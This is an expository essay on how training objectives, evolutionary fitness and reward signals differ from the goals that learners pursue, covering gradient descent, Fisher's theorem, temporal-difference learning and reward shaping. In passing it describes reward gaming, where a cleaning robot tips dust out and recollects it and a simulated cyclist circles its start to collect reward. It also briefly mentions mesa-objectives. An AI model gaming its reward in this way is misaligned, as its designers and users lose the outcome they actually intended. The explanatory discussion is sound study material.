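# The training objective that shapes a learner and the goals the learner pursues

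## What separates an objective that shapes a learner from a goal the learner pursues?

Natural selection, learning within a lifetime and the training of artificial neural networks all shape how animals or programs behave. Observers can often describe such a process as pushing toward some quantity, such as offspring, reward or a low error score. The resulting animal or program does not necessarily pursue that quantity itself.

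Zooplankton, the small drifting animals of lakes and seas, are a simple example. Many of them swim down around sunrise and come up again at dusk. The philosopher Larry Wright introduced freshwater plankton to the literature about purpose in 1973. He held that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around the animal roughly constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps, while its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, keeps this distinction but corrects Wright's account of the function. Light is the main cue, but oxygen is unlikely to be the reason the response evolved. The leading explanation is predation, since fish probably ate fewer of the animals that left the bright water by day.

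The daily journey needs explaining because an animal that leaves the surface gives up food and warmth, and its eggs take longer to develop in the cold (Gabriel and Thomas, 1988, *Vertical Migration of Zooplankton as an Evolutionarily Stable Strategy*). Two closely related and similar-looking water fleas live side by side in Lake Constance, and only one of them migrates, which counts against some biologists' proposal that migrants save energy. Predation is a better explanation, since the journey lengthened as people added predators in data that the biologist Maciej Gliwicz published in 1986. Gabriel and Thomas thought radiation damage from sunlight was unlikely to matter much, but Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton*, still list harmful ultraviolet light alongside predators that hunt by sight.

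Describing the light as "constant" is also a little too strong. *A marine zooplankton community vertically structured by light* reports that most Arctic zooplankton stay beneath one particular light level across days, seasons and years, but can be at any depth below it, so that level is an upper limit rather than a set point.

Okasha treats safety as a correlate of dim light rather than a consequence of it. The distinction matters because if a behaviour brings about its goal, and the goal in turn brings about a benefit, then reaching the goal also raises fitness, and one could just as well call the goal the function. The plankton case is unclear. Fish that hunt by sight miss prey in the dark, so dimness itself protects the plankton. But Gabriel and Thomas mention that deep water may also hold too little oxygen for the fish, in which case dimness only accompanies safety. On either account,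 light and danger can vary independently. A lamp over a tank with no fish changes the light but adds no danger, and a predator that hunted by touch would make dark water dangerous without changing the light.

A *shaping objective* is the quantity that describes what a process such as selection or training pushes a learner toward, whether or not the learner represents it. For natural selection, the usual candidate is *fitness*, meaning expected reproductive success. A *pursued goal* is an outcome that a system represents and that guides its choice of actions. Someone who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water has a pursued goal. It is doubtful that a water flea has one, since a fairly direct link from light to swimming might fully explain its movement. A *proxy goal* is a pursued goal that was correlated with the shaping objective during learning but is distinct from it.

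### Loss, gradient descent, reward and policy

In machine learning, somebody has to write down the shaping objective. Dickerson and colleagues, for example, used a neural network to sort their underwater photographs of plankton. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers train it by adjusting the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number computed from the network's outputs. The plankton classifier's loss was cross-entropy, which for a single image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the image's label. If the label is "copepod", the loss is about 0.11 when the network gives copepod a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives 0.1.

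*Gradient descent* changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a weight *w*, a loss *L* and a step size η, the rule is

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*.

Suppose the loss is *L* = (*w* − 3)² and *w* starts at 1. The slope there is −4, so a gradient descent step with step size 0.1 moves *w* to 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. We can accurately say that *w* "moves toward 3", even though *w* is a number that doesn't represent a target or choose anything.

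A trained image classifier takes in an image and outputs probabilities. It does not compute its loss, and it has no label to compute it from. The loss explains why the weights have the values they do, but it is not part of how the trained network works. A larger system might come to represent something like its own training objective, but this does not follow from the definition of a loss.

Other systems learn by trying actions and registering the results, which is called reinforcement learning. The *reward signal* is the number, or the brain signal that plays the same role, that a reinforcement learner's updates depend on. A cleaning robot might get one point for each gram of dust that enters its bin. Its *policy* is its learned mapping from situations to actions, such as driving on when there is dust ahead and turning left when there is a wall. A policy this simple contains no pursued goal.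 A policy that worked by representing a clean room and planning how to achieve it would contain a goal, yet the two policies might earn the same reward in the room where the robot learned.

### Selection, learning and choice

Selection, learning and action are nested processes. Selection changes the genomes in a population over generations. Those genomes help build animals that learn during their lives, and what an animal has learned affects what it does at a given moment.

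*Cause and Effect in Biology* (Mayr, 1961) gives an example that involves selection, learning and behaviour. A newly hatched goose accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow, preferably one that also calls. Selection supplied this capacity for attachment, presumably because goslings that kept close to their mothers tended to survive. Learning supplies the object, which could be a passing farmer. In that case, one can describe selection as pushing toward fitness, the learning process as fixing on whatever moved first, and the gosling's current behaviour as staying close to the farmer.

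In cowbirds, by contrast, the inherited program specifies the target itself. A cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, yet once independent it seeks out other young cowbirds without ever having seen one. How much of a goal comes from selection and how much from learning therefore varies between species, and even between behaviours.

Suppose a person hurries across town to reach a bakery before it closes. Selection may have pushed her ancestors' genomes toward fitness. Learning may have pushed her habits toward a reward signal in her brain, if earlier visits ended in pastry and strengthened her tendency to go there. But this afternoon she is guided by the thought of an open shop with bread in it. She need not be thinking about reward or descendants, though she could be, since some people do set out to have many children. A description of selection, learning, or her current goal therefore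 does not settle the other two.

A trained network also has designers, the people who chose its loss or reward. In this it differs from an organism, whose adaptations, Mayr insisted, owe nothing to any purpose of its ancestors or of an outside agency. The designers' *intended goal* is what they want the trained system to pursue, and it can differ from the quantity they wrote down. The makers of the cleaning robot want a clean floor, but the reward counts grams in the bin, which the robot could also raise by tipping dust out and collecting it again. The learned policy might instead head for the corners, because that is where the dust lay during training. AI researchers often call the quantity used in training the base objective. When the trained system itself searches for good plans, they often call the goal it uses to judge those plans the mesa-objective.

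The plankton classifier also has a small gap of this kind. Its makers wanted correct identifications, but its loss measured agreement with labels. To save manual work, the training procedure filled in some of those labels from the network's own confident guesses. When a guess was wrong, repeating the mistake lowered the loss.

### Three kinds of goal attribution

"Goal" has already done several jobs in these examples, and Okasha separates three of them.

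In the mid-twentieth-century debate among biologists and philosophers, a goal meant an endpoint that a process reaches despite disturbance. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the example of the water content of human blood. The body returns it to about 90 per cent from various starting points and by various routes, compensating for outside disturbances. The plankton's light ceiling also fits this pattern. *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche* reports that zooplankton adjust their depth even to short-term changes in cloud cover.

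It is hard to say what the pattern consists in. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl also ends up at the bottom, but hardly anyone would say the marble has a goal. A salmon can head for its home stream after the stream has dried up, so the endpoint that is supposed to define its journey never occurs. Okasha concludes that behaviour alone is far from enough to determine the goal. He thinks that if anything unites the standard examples, it is probably an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps cause the process. But he is not sure that anything does, because it is hard to see what a tadpole growing into a frog has in common with a person writing an article, and because people are prone from an early age to see purpose where there is none.

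Researchers who study animal minds mean something more demanding: behaviour that stems from a mental representation of the goal, along with something like beliefs about how to reach it. This is close to a pursued goal, except that the representation behind a pursued goal need not be conscious or even belong to a mind. Scrub jays that hide food wait while other birds are watching, and they prefer places the others cannot see. The researchers who reported this argue that only beliefs, desires and memories explain it. But a rule of thumb can also produce behaviour that looks like planning. *Portia* spiders scan the terrain and then make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and experiments showed that they are guided by whether horizontal lines are present in their field of view. Experimenters have better methods than watching, such as making an outcome less valuable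 and seeing whether the animal still works for it. Okasha still expects that some judgement will always be needed, because the link between representations and behaviour is so indirect.

Evolutionary biologists often write as if an organism were trying to survive and reproduce. They say, for example, that worker honeybees eat the eggs of other workers because they "want" the queen's offspring to do well instead. Nobody means this literally; as Okasha says, the bee is obeying its hormonal impulses. In a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson picks out a plainer example from the book, a cactus whose spines are its "strategy" against animals that would eat it. These are *as-if goals*, which are credited to a system because the description predicts its behaviour, with no claim that the system represents them.

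Biologists can already say that spines have a function, but Okasha argues that the metaphor of goals adds something, because a function belongs to a single trait and a goal belongs to the whole organism. Talk of goals therefore presupposes that the organism's traits evolved because they serve one end, a condition he calls unity of purpose. This condition can fail, as when a parasite called the liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to swallow it. The fluke needs to get into the sheep, but the ant gains nothing, so anyone who treats the ant as a single agent pursuing its own reproduction will misunderstand its behavior. Wilson replies that unity comes in degrees, in people as well as ants, so one lapse doesn't require abandoning the description. That seems right, and it means that whether an organism has an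 as-if goal depends on how well the description predicts its behavior in the case at hand.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Mayr's paper is best known for distinguishing *proximate* from *ultimate* causes, a distinction that bears directly on this question. He asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes, the immediate influences on this bird, were that the days had shortened past a certain point and a mass of cold air had just come through. The ultimate causes were that an insect eater would starve there in winter and that the warbler's ancestors had evolved a genetic constitution that responds to such cues. The screech owl nesting next to the warbler lacked that constitution and stayed where it was. The two sets of causes are answers to different questions, and Mayr thought many heated arguments in biology came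 from overlooking this.

If an animal represents a goal, that goal is one of the proximate causes of its behavior. An as-if fitness goal describes an ultimate cause as if it were something the animal wanted. An endpoint reached despite disturbance is also proximate, because it describes what the present mechanism achieves, though not how the mechanism works. Someone who confuses proximate and ultimate causes will think a honeybee wants to help the queen's offspring and expect it to find new ways of helping when the old one fails, or will think a network wants to lower its loss and expect it to look for new ways to do so.

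Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping the word "ultimate" because biologists use it both for the history that produced a trait and for what the trait is for. A shaping objective summarises the history. Reading it as what the trait is for suggests that somebody had a purpose, which is true of the people who train a network but not of natural selection.

Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) raise a deeper objection in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*. They argue that Mayr's warbler is an easy case because its migration doesn't affect the seasons. The peacock's tail is harder because it evolved through the choices of peahens, and those choices are proximate events that experience can alter during a peahen's life. Learning and choice can therefore feed back into selection. Similarly, earthworms change the selection on their own water-balance organs by changing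 the soil they live in.

In Gabriel and Thomas's model of plankton migration, *x* is the share of the population that stays near the surface all day, and Δ*S*(*x*) is the reproductive payoff from staying minus the payoff from migrating. A mixture of the two types is stable where Δ*S*(*x*) = 0 and Δ*S* falls as *x* rises. This can happen because the animals that stay near the surface eat the same algae, so each gets less food as their number grows. Which behaviour selection favours then depends on what the rest of the population is already doing, much as the plankton classifier's training labels depended in part on what the classifier had already learned.

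## Does evolution or a learning rule really optimize an objective?

To say that a process pushes a learner toward a shaping objective can mean several things. Suppose a learner has adjustable weights *w*, and a researcher proposes that its learning rule minimizes some function *L*(*w*). The researcher could be making any of these claims:

- The gradient claim: every update points in the direction in which *L* falls fastest.
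- The descent claim: every update lowers *L*, though not necessarily by the fastest route.
- The endpoint claim: the process ends at a minimum of *L*, whatever happens on the way.

If the steps are small enough, a rule that satisfies the gradient claim also satisfies the descent claim. Descent usually leads to a minimum, but a process that always goes down can stop at a flat spot partway or settle in a shallow dip when a deeper one exists elsewhere. For a quantity that a process supposedly raises, such as fitness, the same claims apply with the signs reversed.

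### How to test the claims

Write the learning rule as a velocity for each weight, d*w*ᵢ/d*t* = *F*ᵢ(*w*). If the rule follows the gradient of *L*, then *F*ᵢ = −∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ. Differentiating again, and using the fact that the order of differentiation doesn't matter, gives

∂*F*ᵢ/∂*w*ⱼ = ∂*F*ⱼ/∂*w*ᵢ for every pair of weights.

Mathematicians call the table of these derivatives the Jacobian, so the condition is that the Jacobian is symmetric, meaning that nudging weight *j* changes the update to weight *i* exactly as much as nudging weight *i* changes the update to weight *j*. The rule is the gradient of some function if and only if this holds everywhere.

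The descent claim has a weaker test. By the chain rule, *L* changes at the rate

d*L*/d*t* = Σᵢ (∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ) *F*ᵢ,

which is the inner product of the gradient and the update. The loss falls when this is negative, meaning that the update makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the steepest way down.

The direction of steepest descent depends on how one measures distance between two settings of the weights. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, give the example of a cost (*x* − 1)². At *x* = 2, ordinary gradient descent lowers *x* at 2 times the learning rate. If the same cost is written in terms of √*x* and gradient descent adjusts √*x* instead, *x* falls at 16 times the learning rate. With two or more variables, the direction can change as well as the speed. One cost function is therefore compatible with infinitely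 many update rules, each of them steepest descent under its own measure of distance, or metric.

A rule that fails the symmetry test might still be steepest descent in some other metric. Shoji and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is true of any rule that steadily lowers a loss over some period. But no metric can make a rule steepest descent if the weights travel around a closed loop, since a function can't keep falling around the loop and return to its starting value.

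### A learning rule with one sign flipped

Such loops can occur in a network with only two weights. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, considered a network that multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and should learn to multiply by a target *s* overall. The loss is *L* = (*s* − *w*₁*w*₂)²/2, and gradient descent gives

d*w*₁/d*t* = *w*₂(*s* − *w*₁*w*₂), d*w*₂/d*t* = *w*₁(*s* − *w*₁*w*₂).

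Nudging either weight changes the update to the other at the rate *s* − 2*w*₁*w*₂, so the Jacobian is symmetric, as it has to be. Now flip the sign of the rule for *w*₂ and leave the rule for *w*₁ alone. One of the two rates changes sign and the other doesn't, so the rule no longer follows the gradient of any function. With *s* = 1, the loss now changes at the rate

d*L*/d*t* = −(1 − *w*₁*w*₂)²(*w*₂² − *w*₁²).

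Whether the network is improving depends on which weight is larger. At *w*₁ = 0.4 and *w*₂ = 1, the loss is 0.18 and falls at a rate of 0.30. With the two values swapped, the loss is again 0.18, but it rises at a rate of 0.30.

A network that starts at the first point later arrives at the second. Under the flipped rule, *w*₁² + *w*₂² stays constant because one square grows exactly as fast as the other shrinks, so the weights move along a circle. Starting from (0.4, 1), the loss falls to about 0.09 where the weights are equal, then rises to 0.18 at (1, 0.4) and keeps rising. The circle is too small to reach any point where *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, so the weights go around it forever and even the endpoint claim is false.

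The weights do reach a solution on larger circles. From (0.4, 2) they move a short way to about (0.51, 1.98), where the loss is zero. From (2, 0.4) they also end at zero loss, but the loss first rises from 0.02 to about 4.7. The endpoint claim can therefore be true of a process that increases the loss for much of its run. Ninou and colleagues describe the same two regimes, convergence and small oscillations. They put the boundary between them at *w*₁² + *w*₂² = *s*, but it should be 2*s*, since circles smaller than that never touch the curve of solutions.

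Flipping one rule out of two is a drastic change, but in larger networks Ninou and colleagues could flip a chosen fraction of the rules. The effect depended on which weights had flipped rules, and networks with many more hidden neurons than inputs tolerated the flips best. With flips in the weights from the inputs to the hidden layer, the zero-error solutions became unstable once there were more than about 0.3 inputs per hidden neuron. In simulations, the weights then changed chaotically and performance collapsed. With flips in the readout weights, which lead to the output, the solutions could stay stable with up to about half of the rules flipped. Even past that limit, the error often spiked and then fell again as the network reached another solution.

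A few flips could even speed up learning, as when flipping the rule for a single readout weight in a nonlinear network with 1,010 weights made it learn faster than gradient descent. This is probably because gradient descent slows down near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat, and temporarily increasing the loss can move the weights away from them. The networks were small, with two layers, one output and random inputs, so the results are evidence that learning can work without following a gradient, but not that large networks would benefit.

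### Why brain circuits might not follow a gradient

Biological neurons give a reason to take sign flips seriously. Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, which is called Dale's law. Many models of learning use a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the neurons it joins are active together.

Suppose a neuron receives one connection from an excitatory cell and one from an inhibitory cell, and outside input tends to activate both cells at once. Strengthening the excitatory connection makes the neuron more active, so the Hebbian rule strengthens the inhibitory connection faster. Strengthening the inhibitory connection makes the neuron less active, so the rule strengthens the excitatory connection more slowly. These two influences have opposite signs, so the symmetry condition fails. Ninou and colleagues prove this for a linear model with weak connections.

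The proof doesn't apply if the inhibitory cells get no input from outside the circuit. In that case the troublesome terms vanish, and a circuit of this kind, which Pehlevan and colleagues proposed in 2015, does follow a gradient. The brain's variety of learning rules also doesn't prove that it lacks an objective, since different cells might need different rules to follow the same gradient. But direct evidence that brains use gradients is still lacking, so someone who says that a brain circuit "minimizes" something should say which of the three claims they mean.

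### Does selection maximize fitness?

Biologists have argued for most of a century about whether evolution optimizes an objective. Ecologists often assume that natural selection maximizes fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that any such principle holds in general. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch distinguishes four possible meanings of "maximizes" here.

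| | Where evolution settles | Which way selection pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | MAX-A: an equilibrium is stable if and only if mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Fitness of each individual | MAX-C: an equilibrium is stable if and only if every organism has the feasible phenotype that maximizes its own fitness | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population toward such a state |

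MAX-B is the descent claim with the sign reversed, and MAX-A is close to the endpoint claim. Some theorists also make the gradient claim. In Russell Lande's equation from the 1970s, the change in a population's average traits is *G*∇ln *W̄*, where *W̄* is mean fitness and *G* is a matrix of genetic variances and covariances. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls this "literally gradient ascent", with *G* as the metric. This holds if the fitness of a given set of traits stays the same while the population evolves. When fitness depends on the traits of others in the population, the equation needs a correction term, and mean fitness may not increase at all.

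Mean fitness does rise in some standard models, such as those in which a single gene locus affects survival, mating is random and each genotype has a fixed fitness. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in the two-locus two-allele model with weak selection*, it also rises with two loci if selection is weak and the loci are inherited independently. Mutation must also be rare, because frequent mutation can lower mean fitness faster than selection raises it (*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, 2026).

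The best-known counterexample is a two-locus model that the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1964. According to Deakin's *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (1973), Moran proved that mean fitness doesn't depend on gene frequencies alone, that populations can reach equilibrium where mean fitness is not stationary, and that mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

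This happens because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that organisms carry one copy of each gene, that types *AB* and *ab* have fitness 1, and that the mismatched types *Ab* and *aB* have fitness 0.5. A population that is half *AB* and half *ab* has a mean fitness of 1. After one round of random mating, with the two genes inherited independently, a quarter of the offspring are mismatched and mean fitness falls to 0.875. Selection favours genes that do well in their present carriers, regardless of which genes they will be combined with in the next generation.

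### A prisoner's dilemma

Mean fitness can also fall without sex or recombination. Suppose members of a population meet in pairs, play a prisoner's dilemma, and have offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Offspring copy their parent's strategy.

With 90% cooperators, a cooperator averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and a defector averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population mean is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. Defectors do better, so their share grows. If *x* is the share of cooperators, mean fitness is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which falls as *x* goes from 1 to 0. Selection therefore lowers mean fitness from 2.89 to 1, its value when everyone defects.

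This is a counterexample to both claims about mean fitness, but it fits the claims about individuals better. Once everyone defects, a lone cooperator would get 0 rather than 1, so each organism has the best available strategy given what the others are doing (a Nash equilibrium). The share of defectors rises throughout, but a quantity can increase without being an objective worth attributing to the process.

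The sickle-cell gene is one counterexample to the claims about individuals. People with one copy of the gene resist malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell disease and people with none lack the protection. One-copy carriers keep the gene in the population, but their children can inherit two copies or none, so the population never consists only of the fittest type. The game theorist Peter Hammerstein answers that such equilibria are temporary, like the stops of a streetcar. He argues that, given time, a mutation may get around the genetic obstacle, and that the final stop will be a Nash equilibrium.

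Birch accepts this only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genetics is flexible enough. Theory can't settle whether these conditions hold. He suggests looking for maximization principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether a particular trait evolved under those conditions. The same applies to as-if goals, because saying that an animal behaves as if it wants to maximize its fitness assumes that something like MAX-C holds for the trait in question.

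### The dispute over Fisher's theorem

Natural selection doesn't always raise mean fitness. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, it favors defectors, even though a population of defectors has lower mean fitness than a population of cooperators. What the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, can seem to prove otherwise. It states that the rate of increase in fitness at any time equals the genetic variance in fitness at that time, and a variance can't be negative.

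In 1972 George Price proposed another reading, on which Fisher meant only part of the change. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, gives a short derivation. Let *p* be the list of gene frequencies and *b* the list of the genes' average effects on fitness, so that mean fitness is the sum of their products, *b*·*p*. If a prime marks the next generation, the total change is

Δ(*b*·*p*) = *b*·Δ*p* + *p*′·Δ*b*.

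The term *b*·Δ*p* is the change in mean fitness that would occur if gene frequencies shifted but each gene's effect stayed the same. Fisher's theorem is about this term, which equals the additive genetic variance in fitness when mean fitness starts at 1. The additive genetic variance is the part of the variance in fitness that one can predict by adding up the genes' separate effects.

Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, makes a similar split for types that simply copy themselves, as cooperators and defectors do in the prisoner's dilemma. At 90% cooperators, the growing share of defectors contributes +0.325 to the rate of change of mean fitness, which equals the variance in fitness. But everyone also meets fewer cooperators, which contributes −0.530, so mean fitness falls at a rate of 0.205.

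Hardly anyone now disputes the mathematics, but there is still dispute over whether the positive term should be called "change due to natural selection". Birch thinks it shouldn't, because selection alters the gene frequencies on which the genes' effects depend, and so also causes part of the negative term. One could say that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, counting other genes as part of the environment. Birch replies that this makes the principle empty in the cases that matter, because in those cases selection can't act without changing the environment.

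Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends Fisher. He argues that selection has no foresight, so a measure of it should use only current circumstances. He compares two populations with the same genotypes and the same fitnesses, one that mates at random and one that self-fertilizes. Mean fitness rises in the first year by 0.007 in the randomly mating population and by 0.022 in the other, because genes pair up differently in the offspring. Fisher's term is 0.011 in both, as one would want from a measure of selection. Grafen also notes that if crowding holds a population at a constant size, mean fitness never changes, however much adaptation occurs.

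This is a good case for Fisher's term as a measure of how strongly selection is acting. It doesn't support the claim that selection raises mean fitness, and Grafen sets the question of fitness maximization aside. Frank sees no way to resolve the dispute between the two camps and recommends understanding both. He compares Fisher's term to gradient descent, which also calculates the effect of changing each weight with everything else held fixed. The comparison is helpful, but when a network's weights change by a small step, the separate effects add up to almost the whole change in the loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, the part that Fisher's term leaves out is larger than the term itself, and taking smaller steps doesn't shrink that part relative to the term.

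### Temporal-difference learning

Even in machine learning, where engineers choose the rule, some popular methods don't follow the gradient of a fixed function. One is temporal-difference learning, which neuroscientists also use as a model of dopamine signals. It learns to predict future reward. Let *V*(*s*) be the current estimate of the total reward to come after situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less by a factor γ per step. When the learner moves from *s* to *s*′ and receives reward *r*, it computes the error

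δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

and adjusts its weights to move *V*(*s*) toward *r* + γ*V*(*s*′). It corrects one guess using the next guess.

Temporal-difference learning changes only *V*(*s*) and treats *V*(*s*′) as if it were a fixed target. Gradient descent on the squared error δ² would adjust both estimates until they agreed, because δ depends on both. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) notes that the temporal-difference update leaves out one term of this gradient, and that what remains is not the gradient of any other objective.

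The symmetry condition explains why. Suppose a bus goes from stop A to B to C and back to A, and a learner keeps a separate estimate of future fares for each stop. The update at A uses the estimate for B, so raising B's estimate raises A's update. Raising A's estimate doesn't change B's update, which uses the estimate for C, so the influence between A and B is not symmetric.

The method still works in many cases. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, studied the version in which the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. On average, the update makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction to the final weights, so small steps bring the learner closer to them. The descent claim is therefore true of the average update if *L* is the distance to the final weights. But that distance is little use for predicting where learning will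 end, because computing it requires knowing the final weights. With a nonlinear network, the weights can diverge, and there may be no final weights.

One can also describe each step as a gradient step on a loss whose target is the learner's own current estimate. The target moves when the estimates change, so the next step is on a different loss. Researchers who wanted a fixed objective had to design other algorithms, such as GTD2 and TDC, both listed in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020).

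### The loss of a trained network

When engineers train a network by ordinary gradient descent, learning literally follows the gradient of a loss, since the training program computes that gradient and uses it to update the network's weights. The loss is written in the training code, so nobody has to infer it from the network's behaviour, as they would with an animal or a brain circuit.

The descent claim is only approximately true. A step that is too large overshoots. In the earlier example with the loss (*w* − 3)², a step size of 1.1 instead of 0.1 would move *w* from 1 to 5.4 and raise the loss from 4 to 5.76. Engineers also usually compute each gradient from a small batch of examples, so a step that helps with one batch can make the network worse on the rest of the data. Many training programs add momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one and can briefly raise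 the loss. As for the endpoint claim, engineers generally stop training a large network when the budget runs out or the results are good enough, and they seldom have evidence that it has reached a minimum.

A modern language model is also trained on several losses in turn. Its developers usually begin by training it to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, using the same cross-entropy loss as the plankton classifier. Then they typically train the same weights to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next, and its reward may come from a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

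Each stage of training starts from the previous stage's weights, and lowering the new loss can raise the old one. A model that learns to give helpful answers may become worse at predicting ordinary web text. Developers often add a penalty for differing too much from the earlier model, which limits this effect but also changes the loss. If they retrain the network that supplies the rewards partway through a stage, the loss changes again. So each step has a definite loss, but there may be no single loss that training as a whole lowered, and the final weights need not be at a minimum of any of the losses used.

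## When does attributing a loss to a brain or network explain anything?

No training code records what objective shaped a brain circuit, so a researcher has to infer it from the circuit's behaviour or from the way its connections change. But some objective can always be found to fit, even if it explains nothing. Let *L* be 0 if a system does exactly what it does, and 1 if it does anything else. Every system, including a brick, minimizes this function. The neuroscientists Bredenberg and Savin (2023) similarly warn in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* that a theory of the brain simplifies nothing and predicts nothing if its "objective" is that everything should happen just as observed.

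### Many losses fit the same learning

Even if we exclude contrived functions, weights that minimize one loss also minimize infinitely many others. If a circuit's weights settle at values that minimize a loss *L*, those values also minimize any increasing function of *L*, because such a function preserves order. For example, they minimize *L*² when *L* is never negative.

The ambiguity remains even if we watch the circuit learn. *Normative theories of synaptic plasticity for representation and perceptual discrimination* (Bredenberg, 2022) proves that a small update that lowers *L* also lowers every smooth, strictly increasing transformation of *L*. In the earlier example with the loss (*w* − 3)², one step moved *w* from 1 to 1.4 and lowered the loss from 4 to 2.56. The same step lowers the square of the loss from 16 to about 6.55.

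These alternatives are fairly harmless, because they all give the same ranking of any two weight settings. But some alternatives give different rankings. For example, a rule that shrinks two weights toward zero by the same proportion at every step lowers both *w*₁² + *w*₂² and *w*₁² + 10*w*₂². The weights (0, 1) have a lower loss than (2, 0) on the first measure (1 against 4) but a higher loss on the second (10 against 4). We could determine the loss up to a constant if we knew that the rule followed a gradient and knew the metric, but for brain circuits nobody knows either.

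Bredenberg and Savin therefore recommend thinking of a learning rule as lowering a family of objectives. They add that one objective can "masquerade" as another. For example, some theorists have proposed that changes in connections keep a cell's excitatory and inhibitory inputs in balance, but later theories treat this balance as a by-product of learning to predict sensory input.

### A corridor with three rewards

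Rewards are ambiguous too. Imagine a corridor with two places, A and B, and a goal beyond B. At A a learner can wait or step to B. At B it can wait, step back to A, or enter the goal, which ends the trial. Later rewards count for less by a factor of 0.9 per step. The obvious reward function pays 1 for entering the goal and nothing for anything else. Here it is beside two others:

| Move | Plain reward | Shifted by 1 | Shifted by 2 |
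|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Wait at B | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| B back to A | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| B to goal | 1 | 0 | −1 |

All three reward functions rank every policy in the same order, even though someone who saw only the middle column would probably think the task was to get to B, and the last column gives a negative reward for entering the goal. Walking straight from A to the goal earns 0.9 under each function: 0.9 × 1 under the plain reward, 0.9 + 0 under the shift by 1, and 1.8 − 0.9 under the shift by 2. Pausing once at B on the way earns 0.81 under each, and pacing back and forth forever earns 0. Starting from B, every policy's total falls by the size of the shift, so the order stays the same.

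The general recipe comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount. In the corridor, Φ(B) is 1 or 2 and the other potentials are 0. The learner gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, and the discount makes the two amounts cancel. Only the potential of the starting state is left over. As Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out, this holds for every policy and not just the best one, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

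Without the penalty for stepping back, a learner facing the middle column could collect 0.9 on every other step by pacing between A and B, for a total of about 4.7, and would never enter the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from rescaling, any change to the reward outside their recipe can alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

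So even unlimited observation of perfect behaviour would not distinguish the three corridor rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of this kind of ambiguity remains with different types of data. They also note that the ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidate rewards lead to the same result in the intended use.

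Two attributions that fit the same behaviour can make different predictions when conditions change. The plain reward and the shift by 2 fit all the old behaviour equally well. A discount of 0.9 can stand for a one-in-ten chance that the trial is cut short after each step. Suppose an experimenter raises that chance to one in two and leaves the rewards alone. Under the plain reward, a learner at B should still enter the goal. Under the shift by 2, it should wait, because entering gives a total reward of −1 and waiting forever gives −0.4 on average.

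### What an attribution needs

An attributed objective should be simpler than the data it summarises. Bredenberg and Savin judge an objective by its simplicity and by how many phenomena it explains, and there is a trade-off between the two. Some early theories held that sensory neurons learn to find the directions in which their inputs vary most. This objective is simple, but it uses only the averages and correlations of the inputs, so it can't explain why some neurons respond to textures or kinds of object. An objective with enough adjustable parts could fit all of these responses without explaining them.

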